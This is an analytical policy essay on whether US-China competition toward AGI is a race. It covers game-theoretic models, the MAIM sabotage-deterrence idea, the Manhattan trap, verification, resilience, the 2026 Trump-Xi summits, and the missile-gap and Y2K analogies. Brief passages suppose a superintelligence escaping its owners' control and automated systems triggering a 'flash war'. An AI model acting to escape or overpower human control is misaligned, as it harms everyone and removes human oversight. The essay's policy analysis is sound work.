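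Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. As that chance rises, the ordinary profits from patient development matter less. If the gain from rushing exceeds the shared cost, the difference therefore counts for nine times as much when the chance is 50 percent per round as when it is 10 percent. Warnings that AGI is imminent could thus make restraint harder even if nobody mentions China.

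The model has limits, most of which Abraham and colleagues point out. It assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which removes much of the uncertainty behind a security dilemma. It also leaves out any advantage in coming second, although copying a finished system could be much cheaper than inventing it. Other models leave more room for cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared risks that accumulate and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these models, so although they can show what would produce a race, they can't establish whether one is happening.

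There is a little evidence that real people behave as the game predicts. In one of RAND's exercises, Smith and colleagues found that players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. The players chose their own beliefs, so aggressive people may simply find first-mover advantages more plausible. Belief in a first-mover advantage is also close to official American policy. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, says the administration's July 2025 AI plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

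### Why a bid for monopoly invites sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept that a state with sole control of superintelligence might dominate all the others. They think a bid for such control would fail for that reason, because any rival with nuclear weapons and competent hackers would act to stop it. A Manhattan Project for superintelligence would need an enormous site that satellites could see, and a large fraction of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

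A rival could start by spying on the project's staff, then quietly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

In the simple game, the risk of sabotage lowers the expected value of the prize. If a state expects a 50 percent chance that sabotage will leave it with nothing, a prize of 4 is worth only 2 to it. That brings back the first version of the game, in which trust can prevent a race.

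The threat is stabilising only if each side can tell an ordinary data centre from one used in a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend inspections, data centres far from cities, and a clear understanding of which attacks would count as an escalation. They also want formal understandings not to fortify data centres, like the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. Burying a very large data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

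The history they cite is less reassuring than the theory. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the Kennedy administration considered crippling China's bomb programme. Neither attack happened, and both countries built nuclear weapons. Rivals do sometimes sabotage each other, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but a president planning an AGI project could reasonably hope that China would hesitate too.

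Retaliation might not deter a saboteur either. Karl Mueller, the RAND political scientist who contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a country losing the race might welcome damage to both sides' projects, much as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen. A covert attack might also be impossible to trace. If Washington blamed Beijing for an ordinary software fault, MAIM could start the conflict it was meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

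MAIM would itself require a lot of preparation, some of it alarming. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects, so that they never have to use missiles. But a Chinese official who found American malware in a data centre's cooling system would have no way of knowing that it was meant to preserve stability.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race using the assumptions that motivate it. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including a way to escape nuclear retaliation, and that governments know this. There is little reason to race without these assumptions, but they also imply that a race has three serious dangers.

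One risk is war. If American superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has reason to attack before the project is finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then it wouldn't be racing either. Keeping the project secret is unlikely to work, because it needs giant data centres. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that slowing down for safety would risk losing it. China would have less reason to attack if it could steal the models, but then the American lead would disappear.

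Another danger is loss of control. A system able to overpower China's armed forces could presumably overpower America's if it escaped. It would also have to improve extremely fast to get that far ahead of every rival, leaving little time to check that the controls still worked.

The last danger is that winning a race to defend democracy could make a coup easy, because whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners.

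The argument is strong against a race for superintelligence but has little force against more limited competition. Someone who wants AI a year ahead of China's, and expects the benefits to arrive gradually, can reject the assumption of a decisive advantage and so ignore the trap.

Katzke and Futerman also assign payoffs to a game like the one above: 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table appears to swap the last two, which would contradict the text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible. That follows if mutual restraint really is worth so much more than racing, but they chose the numbers as an illustration.

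### The case for racing

In both versions of the simple game, a state that knows its rival will race should race too, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. So an American official who is convinced that China will pursue AGI whatever the United States does has a good reason to favor racing. The commission's members made a similar argument.

Katzke and Futerman themselves give the clearest version of this case. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence. It considers that outcome just as bad as losing control itself, whether China loses control of the system or uses it to dominate everyone else. A government that cares about national survival will accept the 10 percent risk to avoid the 20 percent one.

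Those who favor racing can add that promises to pause are hard to check. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project, but they also call a voluntary pause implausible, because armed forces want the abilities it would ban, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A large lead could also improve safety, because a country two years ahead can stop for six months to test a model, while a country two weeks ahead probably can't. And American companies are already racing each other, so a government that stayed out might lose its influence over the race without stopping it.

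These are serious arguments, especially the last. But the comparison of 10 and 20 percent works only if an American race adds no other danger. Racing would be the worse choice if it also brought an 11 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, or if an agreement could cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent.

The argument for a safety lead also assumes that the leader would use it to work on safety. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. He adds that outside testing before a model's release had shrunk to days or weeks by 2025, whereas in 2023 companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Better testing methods explain some of that change, but a leader with time to spare would not behave this way.

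### Would the winner take all?

James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, disputes the belief that drives the second version of the game. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI won't undo the effects of nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it, because North Korea might destroy a city or two in response. An AGI that made its owner much richer or better armed wouldn't change that.

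AGI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts that it could do either. Finding every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at once would require thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its codes off any network, and smuggle bombs in by sea if missiles stopped working. He therefore sees no case for an intensive arms race or a preventive attack. On his view, the game's payoff for racing alone falls back towards 2.

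Fearon is persuasive about conquest, but countries also care about smaller gains. He grants that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also worries more about terrorists with engineered diseases than about a Chinese victory, and that threat is a reason to prepare for AGI even if there is no race.

The technology analyst Dan Wang reaches a similar view by looking at Chinese companies. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes his argument that Chinese laboratories are not years behind and could build a superintelligence soon after the United States did, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. Unless the advantage is immediately decisive, the United States would probably not keep its monopoly for long. The institute's Sam Roggeveen adds the qualification that being first with the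 bomb mattered enormously during the Second World War, but coming second mattered much less in the Cold War.

But Karl Mueller warns that a false belief can do as much harm as a true one. If Chinese leaders think an American AGI could disarm them, they may act on that belief even if Fearon is right. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. Unfortunately, AI companies have much more influence than the American government over how that potential is described. They have investors to attract and have often used the race with China as an argument in Washington.

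Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when each side is guessing at what the other has, so a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow one. Once built, AGI might help governments predict how a blockade or sanctions would turn out, so that fewer crises begin with a misunderstanding. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. He describes a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010.

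Kreps's case depends mainly on openness, but a race gives governments reasons to hide things. She admits that a state could be at a disadvantage if it opened up and its rival didn't. Openness would raise each side's estimate of q whether they moved fast or slowly, so it gives them little reason to hurry. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, an estimate that looks long given the progress of 2026.

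### Could either side check?

An agreement to hold back would need a way to catch cheating. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. The problem is smaller when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and has few ties to the rest of the economy.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the world's largest data centres, which satellites can see, and would be separate from ordinary business until it succeeded. But Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose research they rely on, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because the same systems run supply chains and drone swarms, and inspections would reveal too much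 about both.

Katzke and Futerman disagree with Vaynman and Volpe partly because they imagine one dedicated project, while Vaynman and Volpe imagine a technology that spreads widely. The most advanced public models of 2026 are commercial products, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's view better. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would be harder if developers could train advanced AI with much less computing power or spread the work over many sites.

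Vaynman and Volpe would settle for making military AI recognisable. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies whose military systems would carry digital watermarks or use distinct hardware. Companies might join to keep their access to government contracts. The cartel could make it easier to tell an attack drone from a delivery drone, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a more powerful model.

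Brundage is more hopeful about limits on the models themselves. Only a few firms make the best chips, and each chip can do a limited number of calculations per second. Inspectors who knew where the chips were could ask each country to account for most of its computing power and try to shrink the unaccounted part, which he calls "dark compute". This would be harder if China built up its own chip industry. Arms-control treaties took years of research and negotiation, so this kind of preparation has to start before a crisis.

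### Riding it out

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, aims to make losing the race less frightening, rather than to win it or slow AI down. The United States would develop counters to an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons and make its own AI industry harder to cripple, which should make an enemy less tempted to attack. The idea comes from the developments that steadied the Cold War, presumably including the submarines that let each superpower survive a first strike and hit back.

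In the first version of the game, resilience raises a state's payoff for holding back while its rival races. If that payoff rises from 0 to 0.5, holding back makes sense when the state sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back too, instead of one in two. If the winner takes all, the same increase isn't enough to make holding back better than racing.

But American resilience also lowers the prize for China, because China would gain less from having AGI first. If China's prize fell from 4 to 2, its leaders would again have a reason to hold back if they trusted Washington. American resilience doesn't lower the prize for the United States, so an American government that expected AGI to bring it dominance would still be tempted to race, and China would then have to race as well. Rideout therefore works best if Washington stops hoping for a monopoly or if China becomes resilient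 too, though the Pentagon would find it awkward to want a more resilient China.

A more self-interested argument for resilience may be more persuasive. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, finds that even small advantages in resilience could add up to a decisive edge over time. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, offers a combination of resilience, mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

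Resilience has drawbacks too. Mueller points out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a country pays for most defences in advance, and that an attacker can then attack whichever weak point remains. Private companies may also resist duplicating expensive equipment for a war they don't expect.

### What China is doing

China's main public programme for AI, called AI Plus, aims to increase adoption. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched it in August 2025 with targets for the adoption rate of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. How impressive that would be depends on what officials count as adoption, and local governments will have good reason to count generously. Because the targets measure how widely people use AI, a country could meet them without having the world's most intelligent model.

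Georgetown's CSET finds that the Chinese state supports both aims at once and is trying several routes to AGI. Besides large language models like DeepSeek's, Chinese researchers work on AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect brains to computers, and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely route to an early form of AGI, and China has taken steps toward a city-scale trial of it.

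This makes Chinese policy hard to interpret. If embodied AI is a path to AGI, a programme that puts robots into factories could be industrial policy, a step towards AGI, or both. American analysts have the same difficulty interpreting AI Plus that Chinese officials have interpreting the Pentagon's committee.

China may also prefer to come second. Mueller suggests that Beijing could follow a "fast follower" strategy, letting the Americans take the risks of inventing AGI, stealing or copying what it can, and trying to use the technology better than they do. Sabotaging American laboratories would then be against China's interests. This strategy would fit both AI Plus and CSET's finding, but it is a guess about what Chinese leaders think.

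There is little evidence that American statements about AGI have changed Chinese policy. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, argue mostly from deterrence theory and Cold War history. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the losing countries regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but the Chinese government wasn't playing, so the game is limited evidence of how China would act.

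The timing is also weak evidence for the critics' view. Beijing set its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 seven years before the commission called for a race. AI Plus came nine months after the commission's report and a month after the administration's plan to win the AI race, but an adoption programme would be an unusual response to a threat to build AGI first. However, Chinese leaders might have responded in secret.

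American actions have probably mattered more than words. The controls on advanced chips gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy and develop domestic chips, although the Chinese government had been funding a domestic chip industry since 2014. Mueller likewise expects foreign governments to give actions more weight than words when the two conflict. Chinese officials may have noticed that Congress ignored the commission's proposal.

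Researchers could test the claim more directly by comparing Chinese budgets, military contracts and leaders' speeches in the year before November 2024 with those in the year after. A jump in spending on AGI would be evidence of a spiral only if documents also mentioned the American proposal, since DeepSeek's success in January 2025 would have encouraged investment anyway.

### The talks of autumn 2026

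The two governments discussed AI at two summits in two months. If a spiral were well under way, they would probably find such talks harder and harder.

President Trump and President Xi met in Washington on September 25. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they had agreed on a channel for AI safety. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports only that they agreed to continue a dialogue and to discuss how to notify each other of incidents. The US trade representative said there were no specific new developments on AI. Even so, a way to report incidents would be close to the back channel that RAND's players wanted during the simulated attack by rogue AI agents.

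They met for the third time that year on November 19, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC after the trip that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

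Their public positions were further apart. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement on chips or export controls. The United States had also tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting, and analysts told CNA that this would test the détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

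The summits are some evidence against the predicted spiral, especially a simple one in which every step makes the other side more hostile, but only weak evidence that there is no race. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, but both kept adding warheads for years. Neither Trump nor Xi has promised to limit the development of AI, and a country gives up little by promising to keep humans involved if nobody can check whether it does.

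Alarming American proposals needn't end cooperation with China. In November 2024, the same month the commission called for a Manhattan Project, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Beijing presumably understands that an advisory commission doesn't speak for the president.

### How preparations look from Beijing

Most of the preparations debated here are not part of a race, but some look much more like one than others. A Chinese analyst would judge a measure by whether it could help the United States attack or dominate China, and by whether she could see enough of it to tell. The right-hand column in this table is a judgement, since nobody has measured these effects.

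| Preparation | What a wary Chinese official might conclude | Effect on a race |
|---|---|---|
| Published tests of dangerous models | The Americans are worried about accidents and misuse | Probably reduces it |
| Incident plans and a hotline | They want to be able to call us | Probably reduces it |
| Research on verification | They may want an agreement they can check | Probably reduces it |
| Backup systems and safer networks | They would be harder to hurt | Small |
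| Classified tests of dangerous models | They may be looking for weapons | Unclear |
| A fortified data centre | They are guarding against spies, or protecting a bid for dominance | Depends on its use |
| Tighter chip controls | They want to keep us behind | Probably increases it |
| Cyberattacks prepared against AI projects | They may cripple our industry first | Probably increases it |
| Stockpiles of chips or secret military models | They are saving up an advantage | Increases it |
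| Secret development of AGI | They are trying to win | Increases it most |

An activity's place on this list can depend on how openly the government does it. When CAISI published its tests, Chinese officials could read what the United States considered dangerous, but CAISI has stopped publishing them, so those officials now have to guess. Publishing at least the overall results would help, and so would telling Beijing in advance about a war game on rogue AI.

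Verification research is perhaps the most attractive item. It is fairly cheap, and even without a treaty it could help the United States detect a Chinese project. Tools that both countries trusted would be better still, because each side's estimate of the other matters in the simple game.

Experts disagree about fortifying data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, so that no one can build superintelligence in a protected one. Mueller thinks most measures that protect an AI industry are of little use for attacking others, so they shouldn't frighten anyone. Both could be right, depending on the facility. A modest facility that keeps spies away from dangerous models wouldn't need to survive a missile, and the United States could put it where satellites can see it. A vast one deep underground would look like preparation for a monopoly, even if the government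 explained it differently.

The Pentagon's steering committee is harder to judge, because its duties cover both human control of AI and the route to AGI. Chinese officials will get their first good look at its work from the unclassified part of its report. If that part describes China's pursuit of AGI at length while the plans for accidents stay classified, they will see mainly the work most likely to worry them.

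## How a small preparation effort can grow into a large programme

The Pentagon's steering committee has no budget and expires in 2027. If every preparation for AGI stayed that small, critics would have much less to object to. Horowitz and Kahn want officials to keep thinking about AGI, and Mallaby wants compulsory tests of new models. A sceptic could agree to all of these measures and still worry about what they will become in ten years.

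The insurance calculation can account for that worry. In the earlier example, a programme costing $84 million a year for five years broke even at a probability of 4.2 percent. If its budget grew by 30 percent a year, the five years would cost $0.76 billion and the break-even probability would be 7.6 percent, which is still fairly low. If the budget stayed flat but starting the programme created a 10 percent chance of a $30 billion crash programme that prevented no further losses, the expected cost would rise by $3 billion and the break-even probability to 34 percent.

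### How growth happens

Planners usually must choose one estimate from a range to plan for. McNamara (1967), then secretary of defense, said in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case". That is sensible when underestimating a threat could mean losing a nuclear war. But once a budget is based on the worst case, people easily forget that that case was unlikely.

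McNamara's Pentagon sometimes went beyond the intelligence estimates. When planning its forces for 1967 to 1971, it considered what would happen if the Soviets copied recent American advances. It thought this unlikely but within their abilities, and serious enough to require major changes. On this reasoning, every American advance adds to the threat that Americans must plan for. Kuiken's advice to assume that China could surprise the United States at any time could have a similar effect on AGI policy. CNAS (2025) more mildly recommends precautions against worst-case outcomes, which need not mean treating those outcomes as likely.

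New offices add to the pressure. The people who run an office set up to watch for a threat usually know more about it than anyone else in government, and they may lose their jobs if it recedes. This can matter even if they are honest. An AGI office's staff will also tend to take the threat seriously, because people who find AGI unconvincing are unlikely to apply or stay long.

Contractors also gain a financial interest in keeping a programme going. Cancelling it costs particular companies and towns a lot but saves each taxpayer very little, so the companies and towns lobby harder. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that McNamara's collected papers left out the military-industrial complex and "just plain politics", although both affected his decisions.

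Finally, officials who already expect a threat tend to read ambiguous signs as confirmation. If a Chinese laboratory stopped publishing its models, it might be hiding a breakthrough or might want to charge for them. An analyst who treats publication as evidence of Chinese progress and a halt in publication as evidence of secrecy will see evidence of a race whatever the laboratory does.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

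In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to forecast how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy. This table combines figures from the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) with the armed services' views, which *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) describes.

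| Estimate | Soviet ICBM force around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles, possibly as early as mid-1960 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers |
| 1960, Air Force | About 200 missiles |
| 1960, Army and Navy | About 50 missiles |
| September 1961, using satellite photographs | 10–25 launchers |

Even the last figure was slightly too high, so the February 1960 forecast was more than five times the true number.

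The analysts would have preferred not to give numbers, but defence planners needed them. The analysts also reasoned, correctly, that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not prove there was none, but this meant that only photographs of nearly every possible launch site could lower the estimate. Meanwhile the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass production, and CIA analysts accepted his claim. Some people also saw early preparations for two later missiles and thought they showed a wide deployment of the first one, which the Soviets put at a single site.

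British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but estimated the ICBM force more accurately, largely because they started from different assumptions. They did poorly on medium-range missiles, however.

Bird and Bird observe that the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from exaggerated estimates, produced the worst ones. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that someone leaked the Air Force estimate to Congress and that it became a major issue in the 1960 election, but he thought the Air Force had produced it in good faith. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the CIA's estimate was also far too high, and the CIA had no missiles to buy.

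The United States responded to the Soviet launches by starting or accelerating about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. By 1967, McNamara could list 1,000 land-based Minuteman launchers, 656 missile launchers on Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

Correcting the estimate did not stop the build-up. McNamara told WGBH that within three or four weeks of taking office in 1961 he had found that the gap favoured the United States, which had about 6,000 strategic warheads to the Soviets' 300. The administration still put great emphasis on Minuteman and Polaris. He said this was because missiles could respond quickly and no known defence could stop them, which was true regardless of the gap. The false estimates therefore explain only part of the arsenal. But McNamara conceded in 1967 that, with better information about Soviet plans, the country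 would not have needed to build so many weapons.

The Corona satellite programme was a much better response to the uncertainty. Spending on information can shrink a programme as well as enlarge it. In August 1960, the first fully successful satellite brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate.

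AGI would be harder to detect than a launch pad, and Mitre and Predd concede that nobody may be able to tell when a laboratory has built it. An imagined "AGI gap" could therefore last much longer than four years. Outsiders could not test a Soviet missile, but they can test the AI models that companies in both countries sell or publish, which makes AI easier to judge in that respect. Some guesswork would remain about the models that laboratories do not release.

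Governments also underestimate threats at times. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviets would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953, but they tested one that August. Officials who automatically discounted alarming estimates would have made that mistake worse.

### The year-2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers spent the late 1990s finding and fixing this fault, known as Y2K. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) put American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. In early 1997, the White House budget office had expected the federal repairs to cost $2.3 billion, so its estimate more than tripled in three years. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* puts worldwide spending at $300 billion to $500 billion.

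The Y2K bug caused few serious problems. In the United States, some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, a few emergency phone lines had trouble and a spy satellite system worked less well. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* lists failures abroad, including prison doors in British Columbia, dialysis and other medical machines in several countries, and an Italian court system that erased its data for 1999.

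Countries that had spent less also did well. In September 1999 the committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil producers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Most analysts thought Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States, yet none suffered a major disruption.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem offers explanations for this other than American waste. The United States had more computers and more connections between them. Countries that started late could use American software tools and learn from American mistakes. Some organisations abroad turned their clocks back, which postponed the problem, while others switched to manual operation or had extra staff ready. Foreign governments may also have hidden some failures. On an international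 website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported problems in many of them.

The quiet New Year was weak evidence about whether Y2K had been a serious threat. Suppose an official thought beforehand that there was a 50 percent chance the threat was serious, and a 90 percent chance that repairs would prevent disruption if it was. After the quiet New Year, she should still have thought there was a 47 percent chance that the threat had been serious.

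A country that did little to prepare is more informative. If it had only a 30 percent chance of escaping a serious threat, its quiet New Year should lower her estimate from 47 to 21 percent. If clock changes and borrowed software raised that chance to 80 percent, her estimate should fall only to 42 percent. The disagreement about waste is therefore largely about how well those cheap fixes worked, which nobody measured.

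The committee concluded that the spending was necessary, but it had spent nearly two years telling people to prepare. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports Representative Stephen Horn's more independent argument that private firms had also spent heavily and their boards would not have let them waste the money. This is some evidence that the threat was real, but those boards relied on much the same warnings as the government, and their suppliers had equipment to sell. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the committee had complained about reports that dismissed Y2K as a hoax to sell equipment.

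Experts made at least one large overestimate. In late 1998 and early 1999, they expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. A government that kept updating its plans could have saved some money in the final months, though many repairs were unrelated to these chips.

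Y2K is a poor analogy for AGI in several ways. Everyone knew the date, and engineers understood the fault and could set a computer's clock forward to test a repair. The bug also didn't react to the repairs, whereas a rival government might react to preparations for AGI. And by March 2000 people could see that the danger had passed, but there will be no date by which they can conclude that AGI isn't coming.

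The missile gap and Y2K are also limited as evidence because neither began as an office with a few dozen staff. They show how alarm can raise the cost of a programme that was going to be large anyway, which is only part of what critics of AGI preparedness fear.

### Limits that Congress could set

If a programme has an end date, anyone who wants it to continue has to make the case for it. The Senate's Y2K committee closed on February 29, 2000, as its charter required. Its chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, nevertheless asked President Clinton to keep the White House Y2K command centre open to deal with hackers and cyberterrorism, Deseret News reported. Hackers had just attacked several large shopping sites, so the request was reasonable, but it shows how easily a temporary office can be given a new threat to work on. Congress can also keep renewing an AGI office, or let it expire just when the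 country needs it. One remedy would be an outside audit of the accuracy of the office's warnings, six months before the end date.

Triggers set in advance would tie a programme's expansion to something officials can observe. Congress might release more money for testing, for example, only once independent testers had found a model that could do half of a laboratory's research without help. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts at its workshop considered benchmarks poor measures of strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. Those abilities matter more than a test score but are harder to measure, so an official who wants a bigger budget can more easily argue that a model has them.

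A trigger can also come too late. If the Soviet Union had in fact built a large missile force, and the United States had waited for proof of it before building its own, the United States would have been years behind. Policymakers should therefore fund better information at the first trigger and expensive responses at a later one. They should also set triggers for cuts, such as a forecast breakthrough not happening by a stated date.

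With a separate budget, Congress could see what preparation costs and forbid officials to spend the money on building AGI. Much Y2K spending came out of ordinary computer budgets, which probably helps explain why estimates of the American total ranged from $100 billion to $225 billion. But an agency can evade the limits of a separate budget by borrowing staff from other offices or moving costly work into a classified programme. A separate budget also gives contractors a clear target for lobbying.

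Public reporting might have helped in 1960, when the Air Force's missile estimate leaked and became a campaign issue. If the government had published the full range of estimates, voters would have known that the Army and Navy expected about a quarter as many missiles. A government office preparing for AGI could publish its spending, its forecasts and how accurate its earlier forecasts were. But officials may classify the embarrassing parts or write an alarming report to get more funding. Companies also have reasons to withhold information. Congress addressed part of this problem in 1998 by limiting the liability of companies that disclosed their Y2K readiness in good faith, and a similar law could encourage AI companies to report dangerous results.

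The missile gap also supports barring any office that judges how close China is to AGI from building American AGI or awarding contracts for it. Representative Harrigan's proposed initiative would break this rule, because the same staff would track Chinese military AI and study whether the Pentagon should build AGI. The rule would remove one motive for exaggeration, but the CIA's error shows that independent analysts can also be badly wrong. The rule could also deprive assessors of expertise, since many of the people who best understand advanced models work for the companies that build them. Temporary staff exchanges with those companies would help, if staff could not assess their former employers.

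The Institute for Progress's criteria for judging whether a measure would be cheap even if the danger proved unlikely are useful for choosing which measures to start, but they do little to control what happens to a measure afterwards.

### What both camps could accept

In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. The first is a way for people and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful control over their lives. The second is a security architecture that keeps competitors stable enough for anyone to build such an arrangement.

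Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the paper at Fudan University, describes its central ideas as agency and optionality (keeping future choices open). Yuan was most struck by the paper's claim that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose the ability to decide its own course. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want to preserve decision-makers' long-term options.

Advocates and critics of preparation could both accept this aim, and it is a reason to avoid programmes that are hard to stop. Long contracts for a crash programme would reduce a government's options even if AGI never arrived. But agreeing on the aim would not settle most of the argument about spending, because almost anything could count as part of a "security architecture", whether a telephone line to Beijing or a very expensive set of new defences.

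Jackson expects "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in complicated, tightly connected systems. Companies are now putting unpredictable AI agents into such systems. Jackson argues that a country should therefore aim for the largest benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents.

In Jackson's illustration, a country that gets advanced AI late but has 5 percent lower accident costs eventually overtakes the leader. If AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and accidents cost the leader 98 and the follower 93.1, the leader gains 2 a year and the follower 6.9. A follower that starts five years late then catches up in about two years. But if accidents cost the leader only 20, the same 5 percent reduction means the follower gains 81 a year and the leader 80, so catching up takes 400 years. Jackson's argument that a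 safer follower can overtake the leader is therefore strong only if accidents consume most of the benefits. Preventing accidents would save money in either case.

Many of his proposals concern how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, so they need not slow progress. Companies could limit how many actions an agent can take per hour. Operators of power and water systems could keep manual controls that work without AI, and data centre operators could learn to shut down one dangerous system without cutting off every other customer. State and local officials could check in advance whether they have the legal power to order such a shutdown. People worried about present AI or about a rogue AGI could support all of these measures for different reasons. Most would also help before anyone knew whether a person, a foreign government or an AI had caused the damage.

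Even resilience could grow into a large programme. Jackson models his plan partly on civil defence, which remained a small part of American strategy in the Cold War, and partly on the response to September 11, which produced an enormous new government department. Some of his measures have a natural limit. Once a city has a working manual backup for its water plant, it only has to pay for maintenance and practice. His proposed system for the public to report AI misbehaviour has no such limit, because people would keep sending reports and the government would have to keep paying someone to read them.
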